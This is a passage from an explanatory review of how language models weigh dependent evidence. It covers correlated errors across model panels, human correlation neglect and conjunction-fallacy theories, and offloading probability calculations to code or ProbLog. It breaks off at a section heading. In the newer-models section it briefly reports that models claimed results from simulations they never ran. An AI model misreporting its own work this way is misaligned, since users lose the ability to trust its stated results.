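Editors choose which stories to print, and that choice could justify some of what the models did. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims after three copies from one outlet but 71% after three copies from different outlets, and a second outlet at least adds a second editor's decision to print the claim. Editorial choice can't justify phi4's jump from 0.21 to 0.62 when a single outlet printed the same sentence three times. It also doesn't fit the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave a story less credence when told that several papers had reprinted it than when shown only one report.

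A second paper on the same medical trial often adds more information than a copied news story, because it may follow the patients for longer or measure something new. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link the reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. But the second paper can't rule out faults in the trial itself, such as an unrepresentative group of patients.

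According to Bara, even a language model told only to paraphrase a report may correct or extend it from what it learned in training, so the paraphrase can contain new information. Conversely, reports with no common source document can still share an error. For instance, two surveys may question the same unrepresentative group of people, and a record of who copied whom would not show this.

### Panels of models that err together

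Asking several models and trusting the majority is another way of counting reports. If each model is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough panel is almost always right. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

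Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and a few may be right answers that the test marks as wrong. But models that are drawn to the same wrong answer damage a vote as much as models that share a source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

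Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. By the formula for dependent estimates given earlier, the nine votes are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

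independent ones, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. So about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, when the count of votes suggests one in ten thousand.

Some of those errors are defensible answers, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about. Hard questions also make models fail together, even when they share no bias. To account for this, Kohli simulated independent judges separately on easy, medium and hard questions, and difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and the independent ideal.

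*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to the share of models that are right on a question. If each model is right with probability p and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of that share never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.39, the standard deviation is at least about 0.29, however many models vote. The majority is wrong whenever the correct share drops below 0.5, less than one standard deviation below the mean of 0.7.

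The table compares majority votes with the best single model in three studies. The first row is Kohli's panel and the second is the test of Colombian law. The third comes from *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), which used four-option questions in eight subjects.

| Task | Models voting | Majority vote right | Best single model right | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence follows | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.9% |
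| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| Four-option questions | 7 | 88.6% | 95.3% | 99.8% |

A vote can be less accurate than the best model simply because weaker models outvote it, so a lower score alone does not prove that errors are correlated. In the third row, the seven models' accuracies ranged from 63% to 95%. If they had erred independently, at least four of the seven would have been right on about 97% of the questions. The actual vote was right on 88.6%, so shared errors caused most of its mistakes.

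Nee and colleagues got 96.2% by weighting each model by its record on other questions. That is slightly better than the best model alone, but it requires questions with known answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether an answer is correct. Among the strongest judges, the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%.

Newer models have the same weakness. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of the models were wrong on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions and 7.9% of programming tasks, and any scheme that picks one of their answers must fail in those cases. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would be wrong on only 2.3% of the mathematics questions. Pairwise correlations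 therefore understate how often a whole panel fails at once, and figures such as 2.18 effective votes may be too high for the worst cases.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of models with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. In the published examples, the drop was usually about one question in a hundred or less. The largest drop was 4.3 questions in a hundred, on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, but there the diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions in a hundred and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

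Shared errors also distort the results when one model marks another's work. A marking model that has the same misconception as the model it marks will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that marking models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They also simulated hiring, with up to 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, their rejection rates could be multiplied, and only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview from any of the 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, which was the same at every firm.

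*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* shows that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily when it is a mistake the model was already likely to make, and that such errors lower its accuracy more than random errors do at the same rate. So when agents with the same misconceptions read each other's answers before replying, each is most persuasive on the questions where the other most needs correcting.

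## How the errors compare with human ones

People also count one source's information more than once, and economists and psychologists measured this error years before anyone tested language models for it. Researchers can compare a model's errors with the results of those experiments and with psychologists' theories of the conjunction fallacy.

### Double counting in people

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A and B, A and C, and A and D. The instructions explained how the averages were calculated, and participants had to pass a quiz that included calculating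 some themselves before they could begin.

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can undo the averages. In one task the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw A's estimate of 12 and its averages with the other three, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers B's estimate of 9, and the same step recovers the other two. Someone who averages the four displayed numbers gets 9.88, which gives A's estimate a weight of 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%, when all four should get 25%.

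The median answer in this task was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, and the groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann also placed each person on a scale from 0 (fully undoing the averages) to 1 (taking them at face value). In the main experiment, the median was 0.68 for the group that saw averages and 0.05 for the other. Most people in the group that saw averages were close to either 0 or 1 rather than near the median. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error.

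Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the arithmetic needed to correct for correlated information but often fail to notice that they need it. Correlation neglect disappeared when the task had only two computers and one average, although the average on the screen was already the correct answer. It came back when people saw four messages built from the same two computers, even though one message was still the correct answer. It shrank when participants alternated between tasks with and without averages and had to pay attention to which kind they were facing.

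Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found a similar error in people who read invented news articles. They divided 240 Americans into three equal groups. The first group read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite. The second read the same five articles, but with all four positive ones citing the same expert. The third read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

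The first group's average was 15 points higher than the third's, and the second group's was 13 points higher than the third's. Four articles citing one expert were therefore about as persuasive as four articles citing four experts. Participants identified the experts they had read about at well above chance, and asking them to do so before they gave their rating made little difference. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles sharing one. Even among these people, the two kinds of articles did not have significantly different effects, though with about 40 people in each group the test could have missed a partial discount for shared sources.

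People did discount repetition when the story was about a bear on a school campus. Four articles quoting four different witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while four quoting the same witness raised it by only 4. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking.

Unlike the container task, the news task has no exact answer. Readers may reasonably think that four journalists chose the same expert because the expert is good. Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students writing essays and found the same result, but students also choose whom to cite.

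### Four explanations of the conjunction fallacy

Psychologists disagree about why people judge "A and B" more probable than A. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, representativeness, predicts errors wherever the added detail fits the description. Marshall and Meins (2026) tested it in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* with a game that involves no description. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag, and a two-player team wins only if both members draw one. In an earlier version by Fisk and Slattery, the single player and one team member each had 2 blue chips out of 10, and the other team member had 8. The single player's chance was 0.2 and the team's was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, yet 29% of adults expected the team to win. When the single player had 8 blue chips, 9% expected the team to win.

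Representativeness explains these errors only if a likely draw counts as "representative", which stretches the idea. The drop from 29% to 9% may simply reflect that 0.8 is easier to compare with 0.16 than 0.2 is. Marshall and Meins found that adults who made more errors in the chip game also made more with descriptions of people, which suggests a partly shared cause. But thinking aloud reduced only the errors with descriptions, so the causes are probably not identical.

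If people make these errors because they misread the wording, clearer questions should produce fewer errors. Marshall and Meins collect figures that fit this. In one problem, which describes Bill as a rather boring man, 87% of people ranked "an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" as more likely than "plays jazz for a hobby". The error rate was 70% in a study where people rated each statement from 0 to 100, and 22% when people were asked how many of 100 people like Bill fit each statement. These rates come from different experiments, so the format may not account for all of the difference. The chip game leaves little to misread, so wording is unlikely to explain every error.

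Noisy sampling starts from coherent beliefs. In the version called the Bayesian sampler, a person judges a probability by recalling or imagining N cases, counting how many fit, and then moving the result toward 0.5 because the sample is small. If the person's underlying belief is θ and β is the strength of the pull toward 0.5, the average answer is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose β is 1 and someone believes A has a probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.08. If they imagine ten cases to judge A, their average answer is 0.17. If "A and B" is harder to imagine and they manage only four cases, their average answer for it is 0.22. Their answers then break the conjunction rule even though their beliefs follow it. A related theory, probability theory plus noise, replaces the pull toward 0.5 with random mistakes in reading the samples and makes mostly the same predictions.

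Quantum-probability models borrow the mathematics of quantum physics but need not assume that the brain is a quantum device. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the two, and giving an answer turns the arrow to that direction. Suppose that Linda's description leaves the arrow 20° from "feminist" and 80° from "bank teller", and that these two directions are 60° apart. (The angles are invented.) Then:

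- P(feminist) = cos² 20° = 0.88
- P(bank teller) = cos² 80° = 0.03
- P(feminist and bank teller) = cos² 20° × cos² 60° = 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22

The conjunction gets a higher probability than "bank teller" because thinking of Linda as a feminist first moves the arrow closer to "bank teller". In the original model, people always consider the likelier event first. The conjunction's probability is that event's probability multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can never be higher than that event's.

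The four explanations therefore predict different patterns. A double error is a conjunction rated above both of its parts.

| Explanation | When conjunction errors occur | Double errors | P(A) + P(not A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The added detail fits the description | Possible | No prediction |
| Misread wording | The question allows a second reading | Possible | No prediction |
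| Noisy sampling | "A and B" is nearly as likely as A, or gets fewer samples | Sometimes, by chance | Scatters around 1 |
| Original quantum model | A likely event changes how an unlikely one looks | Never | Exactly 1 |

People make many double errors, so a later quantum model by Huang and colleagues adds noisy sampling, which makes the model harder to refute. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that non-quantum models can also produce the conjunction fallacy if answering one question changes the state of mind for the next. It also shows that data on the fallacy do little to narrow down the possible models.

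### Sums that should equal zero

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied a test from research on noisy sampling to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all now old. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the models' probability judgments into sums that equal zero when the judgments are coherent.

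The strike and shipment example shows how such sums can reveal a pull toward 0.5. Suppose that a forecaster's beliefs are correct but every answer moves a fifth of the way to 0.5:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) becomes 0.58 + 0.50 − 0.46 − 0.62 = 0
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) becomes 0.58 + 0.14 − 0.62 = 0.10

The pulls cancel in the first sum because it has two added terms and two subtracted ones. The second sum has one more added term than subtracted terms, so one pull is left over. A sum with two more added terms than subtracted terms has twice that error, 0.20.

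People's answers show this pattern, and so did all four models'. Larger models had smaller deviations. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times, the models' answers also varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's do.

Neither result is strong evidence that models sample, as people may do. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answers 0.5 to every question produces the same pattern of sums. The relation between average and variation is also partly unavoidable, because answers that average 0.95 and cannot exceed 1 cannot vary much. The human data came from an earlier experiment, so the people and the models did not answer identical questions.

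Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that the pattern comes from training models to predict the next word. Under certain assumptions, such a prediction averages over the possible underlying probabilities of an event, weighted by how well each fits the prompt, much as the Bayesian sampler does. All four models in the experiment were trained on next-word prediction, so there was no other kind of model to compare them with.

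### GPT-5 and 553 American adults

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, made a closer comparison. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Huang and colleagues had asked Americans for 78 probabilities each, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio and Trump would win Missouri. Imannezhad and colleagues ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 of these people, telling it the person's age, gender, education and home state. GPT-5 received the original instructions, which included giving first impressions and answering as if the result were unknown. It could see only its seven most recent answers, to imitate limited human memory.

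A disjunction error in the table is an "A or B" rated below A or below B.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction questions with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were double errors | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction questions with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those that were double errors | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average gap between 1 and the sum for the two candidates in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
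| Average gap between 1 and the sum for all four results in two states | 1.25 | 0.001 |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than the human participants, and almost all of its errors were single conjunction errors. Knowing the election result does not explain its coherence, because it made conjunction errors on only 12.9% of questions in a follow-up about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates.

Some of the gap may come from the conditions. GPT-5 reasons before answering by default, even when the instructions ask for a first impression, so the comparison is partly between quick answers and considered ones. The six questions about each candidate's chance of winning a single state also came first, so GPT-5's answers about Trump were still in its context when it answered about Biden. But people also answered these six questions in one block, and their probabilities for the two candidates in a state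 still added up to about 0.25 away from 1.

Runs with many conjunction errors also had many disjunction errors (a correlation of 0.97), while among people the two were unrelated (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues take this and the lack of double errors as a sign that GPT-5 behaves like the original quantum model, but they acknowledge that the low error rates might be responsible.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 used the formula for "A or B". If it gives A 0.90, B 0.30 and both together 0.32, the formula gives 0.90 + 0.30 − 0.32 = 0.88 for "A or B". The conjunction is 0.02 higher than B and the disjunction is 0.02 lower than A, so each conjunction error creates a disjunction error of the same size. The quantum model does not follow this formula. With the angles above, it gives 0.76 for "feminist or bank teller", while the formula gives 0.69. Checking whether GPT-5's answers follow the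 formula could therefore distinguish the two explanations, but Imannezhad and colleagues report no such check.

The correlation may also come from the questions. Half of the runs covered one set of three states and half covered another. The choice of set strongly affected both error rates, while the personal details had little effect, so the 553 runs are closer to two question sets repeated many times than to 553 different participants.

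### The errors of stronger models

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied the kinds of errors models make, rather than how many, in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. They used the erotetic theory of human reasoning, according to which people hold several alternatives in mind and drop the ones that seem not to match new information. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and someone else has a king, or John has a queen and someone else has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace. This doesn't follow, because Sally could also have a king if the second alternative is true.

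A program generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a wrong answer, with stories about subjects such as alchemy so that models could not have memorised them. Richardson and colleagues gave the problems to 38 models and measured the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the theory's prediction. This share rose with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one (rank correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265). Accuracy, which averaged 40.6%, did not rise with the rating.

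Two equally accurate models can differ in how many of their wrong answers are the predicted, human-like ones. For example, if each model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 12 of the first model's wrong answers and 24 of the second's are the predicted ones, the shares are 20% and 40%. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) found that such human-like wrong answers rose from 18% with GPT-3 to 34% with GPT-4.

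The correlation of 0.360 is modest, and models from the same company are not independent data points. As a share of all answers, the predicted errors did not rise significantly with a model's rating. The problems test logic rather than probability, and no people answered them, so "human-like" here means "predicted by the theory". The models date from early 2025 or before. The result therefore does not conflict with GPT-5's low rate of conjunction errors, but it is a reason not to assume that a better model's remaining errors will look random.

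Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which does not affect what logically follows from them. This corrected between 20% and 88% of the predicted errors, depending on the model. Premise order affects human reasoning too.

### Similar errors and similar causes

A model's error is not necessarily one that people make. Bini and colleagues sort models' answers to psychology questions into rational, human-like and other, and count an answer as human-like only if it is the choice people typically make. Even when a model and people make the same choice, the causes can differ. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the decision model Jev was always right on the original conjunction problem and always wrong on an edited version. Its answer to the edited version matched the typical human choice, but Jev gave that answer every time, whereas people's answers vary from person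 to person.

A better test is to change the conditions and see whether people and models react alike. Some reactions match. Instructions that drew attention to the shared source helped both Enke and Zimmermann's participants and GPT-5.5, which was given two papers from one medical trial. GPT-5.5 also identified the independent paper in one task but still credited the dependent one in another, much as people who preferred separate sources in principle were still swayed by a single expert. Other reactions differ. Token bias, such as the effect of renaming Linda "Bob" in a solved example, has no obvious counterpart in any of the four explanations of the human errors.

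Training on human text can explain why models know both the stereotypes behind the Linda problem and the correct answer to it, and why they can imitate people's mistakes when prompted. It may also explain errors that don't appear in that text. Koralus argues that, on the erotetic theory, the same habits of thought lead to both good and bad conclusions, so a model could learn the fallacies from examples of successful reasoning.

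However, this explanation fits almost any result, because human text contains both the fallacy and its correction. It does not explain why GPT-5, which also learned from human text, made almost no double errors when people made many. Next-word prediction does not explain incoherence by itself either, because GPT-5 also writes its answers token by token, and its probabilities for the two candidates added up almost perfectly. Later training, written reasoning and model size are all possible reasons for the difference, but these experiments did not vary them separately.

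### Where the comparisons stand

GPT-5, a strong reasoning model from 2025, made about a third as many conjunction and disjunction errors as members of the public did on the same questions. Most models in the collider studies also correctly treated two causes as independent, which students did less well.

Models have done worse than people in narrower ways. In the collider studies, students seemed to allow for causes that the question did not mention, and most models did not. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* includes a task in which the person who performed a surgery is either a doctor or a nurse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o came about as close to Bayes' rule as 294 people did, but the order of the questions affected them more. Both models nearly always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which means the person who operated must be the doctor. Claude always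 put that probability at 100% when it had first estimated how often doctors and nurses operate, but its median answer was 95% when it made those estimates last. Both models are old, and newer ones may not show this effect.

No study of correlation neglect appears to have given people and models the same dependent reports to weigh. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted such reports almost perfectly when the prompt described the dependence, while many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants, who also had a full description, did not. That suggests an advantage for the strongest models, but the tasks differ. The container task would make a good direct test because it has exact answers and public numbers, but a tester should draw new numbers in case a model saw the published ones in training. Copied news is harder to compare because Yousif and colleagues measured agreement on a scale of 100,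 while the tests of models mostly counted yes-or-no answers about invented people.

There are no matched human scores for ForecastBench's pairs of events or for the disguised puzzles either.

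## Writing the calculation as code or as a probability model

A language model can know the rules of probability and still misapply them. One remedy is for the model to identify the events, the links between them and the probabilities, and for an ordinary computer program to calculate the answer. The program makes no arithmetic mistakes, but its answer depends on the events, links and probabilities the model supplies. ArbitrageForecaster instead corrects a model's probabilities after the model has given them.

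### Text problems with two to ten events

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, tested this division of labour on a set of problems they call BLInD (the Bayesian Linguistic Inference Dataset). A program generated Bayesian networks of two to ten yes-or-no events, filled them with random probabilities, and turned each probability into a sentence. In that format, the earlier example of government permits would begin like this:

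- Support is true with 50% probability.
- Permit 1 is true with 90% probability, if support is true.
- Permit 1 is true with 30% probability, if support is false.

Two similar lines would describe permit 2, and the question might ask for the probability that both permits are true. The answer is again 0.45. Nafar and colleagues kept only questions that involve every event in the network and accepted answers within 0.01 of the exact value. Allowing errors of up to 0.05 made almost no difference, because wrong answers were usually far off.

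They compared two baselines, a bare answer and an answer with written reasoning, with three ways of using a program:

- **Python arithmetic:** the model works out the formula, here 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, and Python evaluates it.
- **Simulation:** the model writes a function that draws each event at random, causes before effects. Python runs it many times and counts the results. This is called a Monte Carlo method.
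- **ProbLog:** the model lists the probabilities and the question in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, and ProbLog's solver does the rest.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 900 problems, 100 of each size.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4, two events | GPT-4, ten events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7 | 8 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
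| Written reasoning | 12 | 22 | 29 | 78 | 7 |
| Python arithmetic | 19 | 40 | 48 | 100 | 7 |
| Simulation | 46 | 87 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| ProbLog | 62 | 89 | 98 | 99 | 96 |

GPT-4 solved every two-event problem when it used Python for the arithmetic, but on ten events it did no better than with written reasoning. It still had to derive the formula, and ten events have 1,024 possible combinations. A simulation needs only a short rule for each event, and ProbLog accepts those rules in any order. The gains therefore came mostly because the model no longer had to derive the formula, rather than because it no longer had to do the arithmetic.

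Models rarely had difficulty reading the problem. When Nafar and colleagues asked GPT-4 only to list the probabilities or the links, it was always right, whatever the problem's size. The weaker GPT-3.5 listed all the links correctly in 73% to 100% of problems, depending on size. Asking for the links and the solution in one request did not always help, because models made more mistakes when they wrote both at once. Llama 3's share of correct lists for ten-event problems fell from 89% to 56%.

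The high scores depend on two features of BLInD. The text states every link with the word "if", so the model never has to decide whether two events are related. Each event also has at most one direct cause, so no problem involves explaining away, as when a storm and a strike can both delay a shipment. Nafar and colleagues also tried 100 problems with more natural stories, adapted from a causal reasoning dataset called CLadder. GPT-4 scored 65% with written reasoning and between 96% and 98% with the three program methods, but these stories also stated the probabilities and had at most four events.

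### Newer models

The three models in the table are old, and nobody appears to have published BLInD scores for newer ones. Current reasoning models would probably score much higher without code than those three did, since Filbry and colleagues found that they can calculate exact posteriors when a formula exists. The models' remaining mistakes on such problems were numerical slips.

Code still helped on a harder version of the task, which has no formula for the exact answer. Without code, models correctly identified that the problem needed a simulation, but then reported results from simulations they had never run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was far from the correct posterior until Filbry and colleagues let it run Python.

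Those problems describe how the data arise, but Sun and colleagues left that for the model to work out. They showed models a list of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all made perfect decisions when they could reason first. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five.

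Part of the reason seems to be that the models made a different assumption about the data. In the true rule, only the number of features present matters, so for a new case with three of the five features, all 50 past cases with any three features are relevant. A model that looks only for cases with the same three features will find about five, because there are ten ways to choose three features from five. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers by a rule that depended on the particular features, the losses fell. The prompt did not state the rule, so the other assumption was not unreasonable, and running the model's calculation in Python would not have changed its answer.

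### A likelihood for each piece of evidence

A forecaster usually starts from a pile of articles and must judge how strongly each one supports an outcome. In many forecasting systems, a language model reads the whole pile and writes a probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, give the model a smaller job and leave the combining to a formula. (LEAP stands for Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting.) For a question with fixed answer options, it works as follows:

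1. The system sets a prior for each option, either from background knowledge, with no evidence in view, or from a neutral default.
2. For each article, a separate request shows the model the question and that article alone. The model reports how strongly the article supports or opposes each option, and gives a short label for the article's original source.
3. A fixed table turns these judgements into likelihoods. Strong support means that the article would be about 0.85 likely to appear if the option is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, a ratio of 5.7.
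4. The program groups articles with the same source label and keeps one from each group.
5. The program adds up the log-odds of the prior and the remaining articles.

Suppose the prior probability of a strike is 0.6 and three articles quote the same union official, each strongly supporting a strike. Counting only one article adds 1.73 to the prior log-odds of 0.41, which gives 2.14, or a probability of 0.89. Counting all three gives 5.61, or 0.996. LEAP also asks the model about each article several times and reduces the article's weight if the answers disagree. Because the last step is a formula, a user can delete one article, recalculate, and see exactly how much it changed the result.

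Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on 347 questions with five models, against a single request that contained the same evidence. LEAP chose the right answer more often with every model. The Brier score improved clearly for Grok 4.20 Fast (0.297 to 0.192) and GPT-5.4 mini (0.274 to 0.210), slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, and not at all for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Only 157 of the questions were forecasts, and the other 190 were research questions with an existing answer, such as identifying a cathedral from clues.

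The next table shows how GPT-5.4 mini performed on 60 of the questions when Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the forecasts were and how often they were right.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One request with all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior added | 0.251 | 0.151 |
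| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated requests | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP, grouping by website instead of source | 0.214 | 0.080 |

The prior mattered most, and without it LEAP did worse than a single request. Grouping by source nearly halved the calibration error, as one would expect if repeated reports had made the forecasts too confident. But grouping removed only about 0.75 articles per question (from 5.12 to 4.37), and there were only 60 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues ran the main comparison five times with similar results, but repeating the same questions doesn't show how well the method would do on others.

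Keeping one article per source discards whatever the other reports add, as does telling a model to count each source once. The grouping can also miss copies. The model labels each article's source after reading only that article, so it can name a shared source only if the article reveals it. A program then merges labels that contain the same words in a different order. It would not merge "union statement" with "press release from dock workers", and a rewritten story that names no source would probably get its own label.

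LEAP groups articles to avoid counting the same evidence twice, but the grouping doesn't cover the prior. In one published example, LEAP forecast the highest price Apple's shares would reach on January 23, 2026. It built a prior centred on $250.74 from seven recent daily highs, then added the previous day's high, also $250.74, as separate evidence. Counting that figure twice reduced the forecast's standard deviation from about $6.40 to $5.70, though it moved the central estimate by only 15 cents.

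### Forecasting agents that keep a written belief

Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster is an agent that searches the web in up to ten steps and keeps a running record of its beliefs. After each search, the model writes down a probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open, then chooses the next search. The model sets each probability by its own judgement, without using a formula to update the previous one.

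Murphy compared the agent with a version that had the same search tools but kept no written belief, on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025. On questions from prediction markets, the written belief lowered the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.044 to 0.028 with Gemini 3 Flash. It made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. On questions from public statistics, the gains were small or absent. (Murphy reports a rescaled score, converted here to Brier scores.)

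Murphy also replaced the model's own updating with Bayes' rule. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The evidence then contributed

log [ (r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5) ]

to the log-odds, where r₁ and r₀ are the two ratings. Murphy multiplied the total by a factor below 1, because search results often overlap and adding them in full would count some information twice.

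On 80 questions with the same evidence, the best version of the formula had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own updating and 0.136 for the prior alone. The formula did worse than the model's own updating even though Murphy had chosen its factor, 0.35, to give the best result on those same questions.

A single factor is a crude correction for shared sources. Suppose three reports would each add 1 to the log-odds if they were independent. Multiplying their total by 0.35 gives 1.05, which is about right if the reports are copies but about a third of the correct amount if they are independent. The factor is the same in both cases, whereas LEAP's source labels are at least an attempt to distinguish them.

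Rating each piece of evidence separately also misses how the pieces affect one another. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent found that the president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and its estimate stayed at 65% through seven more steps. When it submitted its forecast, it lowered the estimate to 28% without a new search result, because it had connected two facts it already knew, that the site's maps were fixed images and that such images take years to update. A sum of separate likelihoods would not have changed here. The site did not make the change in time.

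LEAP's formula did better than a model's overall judgement, while Murphy's did worse. However, LEAP's formula was compared with a model given all the evidence in a single request, and Murphy's with an agent that revised a written belief as it searched. The two also obtained likelihoods differently. The results suggest that the quality of the likelihoods and the strength of the alternative matter more than using Bayes' rule.

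### Writing the whole model

A language model can also decide what the events and links are, and write the whole probability model as a program. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model do this for short stories about sports such as tug-of-war and canoe racing. The language model first turned the facts and questions into code. It then wrote out background knowledge, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and listed which quantities depend on which. Finally, it wrote a program that included those dependencies, and a general-purpose algorithm calculated the answers.

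Wong and colleagues found that the programs matched the background description more accurately when the language model listed the dependencies first. The programs' answers were also closer to people's judgements than the language model's unaided answers were. The study aimed for this resemblance because it was about how people reason, but the resemblance does not show that the answers were correct.

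### A missing link in the program

Suppose a language model writes a program to estimate the chance that a company gets two permits. The first version below treats the two decisions as independent.

```
both = 0
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    permit1 = true with probability 0.6
    permit2 = true with probability 0.6
    if permit1 and permit2: both = both + 1
print both / 1,000,000          # about 0.36
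```

The second version includes the government's position, which affects both offices.

```
both = 0
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    support = true with probability 0.5
    if support: p = 0.9
    else:       p = 0.3
    permit1 = true with probability p
    permit2 = true with probability p
    if permit1 and permit2: both = both + 1
print both / 1,000,000          # about 0.45
```

Both programs run without errors and give each permit a probability of 0.6, so checking the code or the single probabilities would not reveal a problem with the first one. More repetitions don't help. With a million, the first program's answer will usually be within 0.001 of 0.36, which makes it look precise, but the right answer is 0.45.

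The second program must draw "support" once per repetition and use that value for both permits. If it drew "support" separately for each permit, one office could face a supportive government and the other a hostile one in the same repetition. The permits would be independent again and the answer would return to 0.36. The answer also depends on the strength of the link. With approval probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, each permit still has a probability of 0.6, but the chance of both is only 0.40.

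### How often models leave links out

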